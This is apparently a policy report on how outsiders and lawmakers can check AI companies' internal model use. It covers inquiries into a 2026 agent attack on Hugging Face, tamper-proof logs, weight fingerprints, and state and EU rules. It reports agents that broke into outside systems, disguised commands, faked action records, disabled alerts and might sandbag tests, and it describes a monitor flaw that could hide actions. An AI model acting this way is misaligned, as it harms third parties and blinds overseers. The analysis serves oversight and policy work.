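Giving an assessor wide access does not necessarily give the public much evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. This is better than having to trust Anthropic's, but readers still cannot check the claim themselves.

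### What the July inquiry could and could not find

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the July attack, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put its formal start at 26 June, when agents first gained administrator control of the package service, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later, so in practice they investigated one week.

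They had to answer seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the warning signs in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and any other targets the agents attacked from the message board. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards had worked, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repair plans.

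Wijk and colleagues could describe in detail how hundreds of agents organised themselves and why they joined the attack, but they could not tell whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent another attack.

The investigators got better evidence by pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had given them. For the first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI had selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show what the intruders did, but they are a poor guide to how other agents behaved. By the third visit, OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule meant to find every agent that had used the main message board.

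They then tested whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because the board and the transcripts are separate records, a missing transcript would leave messages with no matching action, but the check would not reveal an agent that never posted.

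The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but they could not rule it out.

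OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. According to the public version, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also drew on the inquiry for its own report, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than if they had been produced independently.

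METR and Redwood ran a pilot review of OpenAI's monitors from 21 July to 11 August and accepted tighter limits on what they could publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They did say publicly that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

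### Logs that nobody can rewrite

In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical, because models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A write-once log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted, can help.

An auditor can verify such a log without reading it. A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a completely different number. If H is the hash function, the company calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

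hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If the company sends the auditor the log's latest hash each evening, the auditor can detect if the company later rewrites earlier entries, because changing an entry would change every hash after it. The auditor stores one short number a day and learns no trade secrets.

A matching hash proves that the log's entries haven't changed since the company filed the hash, but not that they were true or that the company logged everything. Agents in the July attack disguised some of their commands as they ran them, and a write-once log would have preserved the false version. Someone could also alter an entry before the evening filing. Hourly filing would shorten that window, and comparing the log with records from network equipment could reveal activity missing from the log.

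### Fingerprints of model weights

When a company finishes a checkpoint, it can compute a hash of the weights, which serves as a fingerprint of the model, and file the hash with an auditor. If the hash of the model that employees use matches the filed one, they are using the same checkpoint that the safety team tested. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷.

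Because even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint, the company has to file one for every version of the model. Companies often convert weights to a less precise number format so that the model costs less to run, and the converted model has a different fingerprint even though it behaves almost identically. The auditor also needs to know that the fingerprint matches the weights actually loaded on the processors, because a matching file in storage may never have run. The fingerprint doesn't cover the model's instructions, tools or safeguards, which can differ between two deployments of the same weights.

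A fingerprint also doesn't show that no other model was running. To check for other models, the auditor could compare the company's total computing capacity with the work in its logs. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors, and its records account for all but 1,000 of them. If one copy of a model needs 16 processors, the unexplained capacity could run 62 copies. To rule out even one copy, the records would have to be accurate to within 16 processors in 100,000, or 0.016%. The comparison would still miss models running on computers that the company rents elsewhere and never declares.

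### Independent tests of containment

Outside testers can also attack the sandbox themselves. As with a company's own red-teaming, a successful break-out is much stronger evidence that the sandbox is insecure than a failed attempt is that it's secure. In the pilot review, METR and Redwood found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

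The result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood before the expansion and had not verified the repairs when they published. An agreement to test containment should therefore include a second visit.

Outside testing has its own risks. In August OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber tests at two outside partners. ITPro links configuration errors behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. If several developers rely on the same tester, one mistake in its setup can affect them all.

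### Proving that something did not happen

A company can make a claim about its models' behavior checkable by narrowing it. No inspection can show that the models have never misbehaved, but an outsider with a complete network log could verify that no session in March connected to an address outside a given list.

Some important claims are hard to check this way. For example, Apollo has to assess whether models attempted to subvert OpenAI during internal use, and an attempt may look like ordinary work. Assessors can then measure how reliably their search finds violations. Suppose somebody hides 50 invented violations among the transcripts and the assessors find 45. They would miss a single real violation 10% of the time, and would miss all three of a set of independent violations 0.1% of the time (0.1³). These figures hold only if real violations are as easy to recognise as the invented ones.

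### Secrets, security and money

Companies worry that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals, and each outsider with access gives thieves another possible target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Practical precautions can reduce the risk of leaks. The researchers in the OpenAI pilot had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information even within METR. These measures don't stop a company from citing secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. A fixed list of redaction categories and a right for the assessor to comment on each redaction help prevent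 that.

An assessor paid by the company it reviews has a conflict of interest. METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts free use of models, which was worth about $400,000 in the July inquiry. It had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it hardly depends on this free use. Goodfire's position is less clear because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

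An assessor that takes no money still depends on the company for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Companies could reduce this pressure by agreeing to fixed terms that they can't end early, or by letting someone else choose the assessor. A shared fund could pay for the work.

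### Models that change faster than reviews

A review of one model can be out of date by the time it is published. Apollo's assessment will last four months, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. Anthropic finished training three successive models between July and October.

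One remedy is to review the company instead of a model. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report this way, to be repeated periodically whether or not a release is due. Another remedy is to examine the training process, which may carry over from one model to the next. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming. It wants third parties to study intermediate checkpoints, practice tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run partly follows this idea.

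After an incident, assessors can also publish in stages. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Internal audit as a partial answer

Internal audit is a permanent function that checks a company's controls and reports to its board, which makes it less dependent on the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues note that it is standard in listed companies and financial services, and propose that AI companies use it to examine their models, the surrounding systems and their governance. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and attack methods change quickly. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about who can approve or stop a deployment last longest.

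For the coding agent, internal auditors could pick 50 sessions at random each month and check whether each one used the approved checkpoint, whether its credentials expired on time and whether a named person had approved any exception. This would help fill the gap thezvi identified, since it tests whether the company follows its own rules. As employees, the auditors can also inspect sensitive systems with less risk of exposing secrets to outsiders.

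Internal auditors work for the company, and the public doesn't normally see their reports. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. An embedded evaluator could repeat a sample of the checks and publish how often the results matched the auditors'. The audit would still need reliable records, because a random sample can't include sessions that nobody recorded.

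### Capability scores that outsiders cannot compare

A checker also needs to know how capable a model is, because that determines how strong its containment must be. Companies measure capability in different ways. For example, outsiders cannot place an unreleased OpenAI model on Anthropic's AECI index without access to both the model and the tests.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a staff survey. METR saw some of this material through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Without seeing the tests, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a change in the measurement.

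Outsiders can better compare companies' internal models if one evaluator runs the same tests on all of them, as METR began to do in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The test conditions also have to match. If one model gets ten times as much computing power per attempt as another, or if only one of them still refuses requests, their scores will differ even if the models are equally capable.

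## What laws require and what has been proposed

Voluntary agreements give outside assessors only the access a company chooses to grant. A law can compel a company to hand over information, or forbid it to use a model until certain conditions are met. By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act also covered them. All four laws affect internal use, but none requires a company to get a regulator's approval before its staff use a new model.

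### Internal use in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

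SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the threshold could depend on how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output.

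The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are confidential. The developer must publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party, so giving it to employees doesn't trigger the requirement.

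For example, the developer of the coding agent that 200 engineers use for 13 weeks would have to follow its own framework and include any assessment of the agent in its next quarterly summary, which might arrive when the 13 weeks were almost over. The state would not automatically receive any test results, transcripts or monitoring records, and the public would receive nothing about the agent.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March brought the law closer to California's, but some differences remain. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the summaries, and a company needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

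To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Kwon and Casper see this as an advantage over California, because the regulator at least knows which companies to watch. The statement doesn't list the models those companies run.

California has stronger protection for employees who report problems. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who noticed something like the May message board might not be covered by the ban on retaliation, because managing risk is not part of the job, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

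Illinois's frontier AI law, signed on 7 July 2026, is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Its other duties are close to New York's. They include regular summaries on internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

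Under an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped a review its framework required before internal use. None of OpenAI's voluntary agreements with assessors covers whether the company skipped such a review. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

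### The European Union's indirect route

Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act covers most practical internal use, although it has no separate chapter on the subject. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models refer only to "placing on the market", which seems to leave out internal models. But a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding agent is such a system because it combines a model with tools and access to company code. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, and no court has tested this reading. The reading also concerns internal use within the EU, so a model used only by staff in California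 might fall outside the Act until its release.

The Act exempts systems that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this would cover a model trained to deceive for a safety experiment, but not an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system goes into service. OpenAI might have relied on it for a test such as the one in July.

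Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The company also defines its own risk tiers and decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

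The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Law | Trigger | Does internal use count? | Reports | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, for the framework and summaries; no, for the public report | Quarterly summaries and incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
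| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; the model must have a link to New York | Same as California | Quarterly summaries and incidents within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar thresholds | Same as California | Quarterly summaries to the emergency management agency; incidents within 72 hours, also to the attorney general | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
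| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, or putting a system built on it into service | Probably, if staff use it in the EU for more than pure research | Safety framework and serious incidents, to EU regulators; detailed model report only for models on the market | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

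### Incidents that the state laws would miss

The state deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident". California and New York define this as any of four events: weight tampering or theft that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get past controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

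The attack on Hugging Face probably does not meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has reported losses near a billion dollars. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because some of the agents experimented with faking records of their actions. The clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, but that might not matter here because ExploitGym was a test of hacking. The state would still have to show that a few small experiments aimed at an automated scorer had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

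The October case, in which agents weakened OpenAI's alerts during ordinary coding work, fits the clause better. But at least one of those agents may have misunderstood an instruction, which wouldn't be deception.

The incident rules also require companies to report to the state, but do not require them to tell the victim. None of the three state laws' incident deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare intrusion sooner.

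### What happens before release

If a law's duties begin only at release, a company can use a model on its most sensitive work for months before any of them apply, and they never apply if the company doesn't release the model. About 95% of the agents on the July message board ran on an unreleased research model.

Kwon and Casper explain that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. The penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company could refuse and still use the model internally. The department would also have to know that the model existed before it could ask for anything.

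Even if a law covers internal use, regulators can have outdated information because internal models change so often. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company never has to make a new disclosure if it judges each change too small to matter. Anthropic has recently trained models so quickly that a regulator reading a quarterly summary might learn about a model that staff had already replaced.

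Lawmakers have a reason to prefer rules that take effect when a model is released. A release is public and has a date, whereas a research model can gradually become a working tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. Rules that applied from the first experiment would also burden a lot of harmless research.

A law could instead use as its trigger an event that the company's own systems record, such as the first time a model receives credentials for live code or an internal database. That event has a definite time, which an auditor could check against access logs, and it marks when the model becomes able to do damage outside its sandbox. A company might delay the trigger by giving a model broad access to systems it labels as experimental, so the law would have to define a live system by what depends on it.

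### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case relies on general state law, which applies at every stage of a model's life. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) stated his view that developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service".

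One claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The other is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

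OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, that staff saw warning signs beforehand, that models entered the Medicare portal, and that agents disabled alerts. It does not accept the state's account of its conduct and motives. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company knew its models were dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth before safety.

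The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office how often it had lost control of agents during testing. It is not a count of 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents too, which partly supports his point, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

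The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, which would raise the total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

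An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state has asked the court to ensure that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. A judge who granted this would have to decide what safe testing requires, which the legislature has not done.

The suit may also lead other companies to conclude that publishing less is safer for them, because the complaint cites OpenAI's own report on the disabled alerts and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A legal duty to report would weaken the incentive to withhold such information, because failing to report would itself be a violation.

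### What the proposals would require

The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. Most proposals for binding rules would put the burden of proof on the developer. The table shows how each of five proposed controls could work as a legal duty.

| Control | What the company would have to prove | Before which step | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation for dangerous tests | No single failure gives the model a route to outside systems | A test of dangerous skills, or one with safeguards off | The test doesn't run |
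| Waiting period | A set time has passed and outsiders have finished their checks | Practical use by staff | Staff keep using the older model |
| Research with released models only | Each research job used a model that is also available to the public | Use of a model in AI research | The company stops the job or releases the model |
| Shutdown capability | It can stop every running copy within a set time | Any use of the model as an agent | The model doesn't run as an agent |
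| Hazard levels with resident examiners | The model is at the level claimed, and the controls for that level work | Each increase in access | The regulator assigns a higher level or blocks the increase |

### Notice to victims and outside audits

OpenAI supports mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. He wants the rules to apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier. He also calls for shared standards for slowing or stopping development, but doesn't suggest where to set them.

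His most specific proposal would require a company to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security controls its models had bypassed without authorisation, if the models had then materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential data. This threshold is far below a billion dollars in damage. The requirement would clearly cover Hugging Face and probably the Medicare portal.

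The proposal should set a deadline for "prompt" notification, since OpenAI took several weeks to notify the Australian agency. The duty would apply to incidents "during development or evaluation", so a break-in by an employee's coding agent during practical work might not count. Lawmakers could fix that by removing those words. The proposal would not prevent break-ins, but victims could replace stolen credentials sooner, and companies would find it harder to keep incidents secret.

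Lehane also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had passed, two of which concern outside checks on AI developers. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence requirements. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

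Kwon and Casper find that regulators have no independent way to verify the existing state summaries. Audits would address this, but an annual audit mostly covers models that staff have stopped using. It would be more useful for checking things that last, such as access rules, logs and the power to stop a deployment.

### Isolating dangerous tests

A rule on isolation would address the largest group of known break-ins. Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face all began in tests, and the victims had not agreed to take part. Supporters can also argue that the rule would have a limited effect on research, because OpenAI itself says training and most evaluation do not need the live internet.

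Companies would object to the delay and cost, and OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible. The rule could allow for this by requiring a result instead of a particular design. It could adopt OpenAI's own requirement that no single break-in gives an agent access to the internet. The company would have to show that it meets this requirement by attacking each component before the test.

A harder problem is deciding which tests are dangerous. A rule limited to hacking tests would have missed the model that entered the Medicare portal, because its task was to look up health statistics. Lawmakers could instead require isolation throughout training and testing for any model able to attack networks, whatever its task. That rule would cover far more work and cost much more.

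### A waiting period before internal use

When a company deploys its newest model internally, the model has access to the company's most sensitive systems before outsiders have examined it. A waiting period before internal deployment would give outsiders time to examine the model. There is a precedent in medicine. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must give the US regulator detailed trial plans before they begin testing.

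OpenAI already does a version of this, since it required Astra to pass an alignment test before broader internal use. A law would extend the practice to other companies and stop OpenAI from dropping it under commercial pressure.

Waiting makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to test it, and useful tests can take a long time. If the wait were four months, the planned length of Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, staff at a company that trains models as fast as Anthropic does would always be several models behind. A 30-day wait would set staff back less, but might allow only basic checks.

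The 2026 record also supports this proposal less than it supports isolation. None of the confirmed break-ins clearly happened while employees were using a model for practical work, and a model can still escape from a test during the waiting period. Supporters can reply that some of the harms they fear, such as sabotage of research, would leave fewer traces than a break-in. They could also make the wait less disruptive by applying it only to broad access, so that a small group could use the model under close monitoring from the first day.

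### Using only released models for research

A stricter proposal would let companies use only publicly released models for AI research. Thousands of people could then probe any model that helped build its successor. The gap between internal and public models would shrink, and duties that begin at release would cover the models used in research.

OpenAI has made a similar argument for broad release. The Los Angeles Times quotes Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". Their reasoning supports the idea that a company should not keep its most capable models to itself, though they were not arguing for limits on internal use.

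The rule could make some risks worse. A company that wanted to use a new model in its research would have to release it, even if the model could help criminals attack hospitals. It could release a version with strong safeguards and use a version without them internally, unless the law required the same safeguards for both. Regulators would then have to decide how different two versions can be before they count as separate models. A fingerprint of the weights would not be enough to decide this, because it doesn't cover external safeguards.

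Safety work would also suffer. OpenAI's red-teaming of its rebuilt research environment relied partly on an unreleased model, and researchers study models deliberately trained to deceive. Safety research would need an exemption, but many projects advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a better method for detecting mistakes in code could improve monitoring and speed up the next model's development. The EU's exemption for scientific research already raises this difficulty.

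### Proof that a company can shut a model down

Supporters of a shutdown duty, the idea behind the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, can argue that it requires a capability every company should want anyway. OpenAI's Control Room shows that shutdown is technically possible, at least for research jobs. Each company would prove it has the capability through regular drills, with an outsider choosing the time and the job.

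The proof should include an inventory of running models, because a company can only stop the copies it knows about. In July, OpenAI overlooked a running copy. An inspector could test the inventory by starting a harmless job without telling the people who maintain the inventory.

A shutdown duty cannot reverse a theft of credentials that took seconds, and it has no effect on a copy of the weights on somebody else's server. In September, most of the delay at OpenAI seems to have come after a person had begun to review the alert. A law could therefore set a deadline for the decision to shut down as well as for the shutdown itself, although with a short deadline, false alarms would stop a lot of legitimate work.

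### Hazard levels and resident examiners

A law with hazard levels would require stricter controls as models become more capable. At the lowest level, a company might only have to register a model, while at the highest, it would need approval before giving the model access to live systems. Examiners from a regulator would work inside the company to check that the controls exist.

Kwon and Casper cite nuclear power as a precedent for placing examiners inside AI companies. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at the plants and have real-time access to monitoring data. Examiners with similar access at an AI company could learn about an unreleased model without knowing in advance what to ask for. The company could not choose them, end their contract or limit them to a list of approved questions, so they would be more independent than the assessors now at OpenAI and Anthropic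 under voluntary arrangements.

One objection is that a company would have an incentive to place its model at too low a level, and tests may not reveal the error if the model recognises them or deliberately underperforms. The law could partly address this by assigning the higher level whenever the evidence is unclear. OpenAI did much the same in August, when it strengthened controls because it thought Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Another objection is that public agencies would have to compete with AI companies for the small number of experts who could work as examiners. The companies could pay for the examiners through a levy, as New York's law already makes large developers cover the cost of its new office, but money alone would not produce enough qualified people quickly.

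### The case against new rules

The Trump administration has opposed state rules on AI, and the California Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating it. The main argument for a federal override is that a developer should not have to follow many different sets of rules. Existing laws give this argument some support, since a company can have 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours to report the same incident in New York. However, both states can accept reports under an equivalent federal standard, so Congress could remove the conflict by passing one.

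Lehane draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem and wants states to adopt similar rules until Congress turns them into a national standard. He calls this approach "reverse federalism". A ban on state rules without a federal replacement would leave general laws such as those cited in California's suit, which punish a company after the harm and give it little guidance on what to do beforehand.

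Opponents of new rules also argue that companies have enough reason to act without them. After July, OpenAI stopped training runs, rebuilt its research environment and expanded its monitoring, although no frontier AI law required any of this. Companies know their own systems better than regulators do and can change them faster. But OpenAI made most of these changes only after its agents had harmed another company, and it disclosed several incidents months after they happened. Hugging Face suffered part of the damage from OpenAI's weak sandbox, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing damage to others.

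The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Strict rules might drive some of this investment away. There is also reason to doubt that the state will enforce its rules strictly, because its budget depends on the companies it regulates.

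Delay could also help foreign rivals that don't face the same rules. This objection applies most to a long waiting period or a limit on research, which would directly slow American companies, and less to isolation and shutdown controls. Stronger network boundaries also protect model weights from theft, and a rival would gain more from stealing a frontier model than from a few weeks' delay. Lehane replies that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. He also wants compatible international standards, which would reduce the disadvantage only if other countries enforce them.

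*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), says policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a solution because it produces evidence for later laws while leaving companies to design their own controls. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to its main definitions every year from 2027. This approach depends on good evidence, and the state will not get much from short summaries and incident reports that are required only above a very high threshold. The report itself says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

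Penalties are another weak point. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, which a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour. The EU's limit for the same company would be $300 million. A rule that forbids the next step until the company has produced the required evidence relies less on fines, because the company loses the use of the model while it waits. But enforcing that rule still requires someone who can tell whether the company has taken the step anyway, and staff can start using a model without anyone outside the company noticing.
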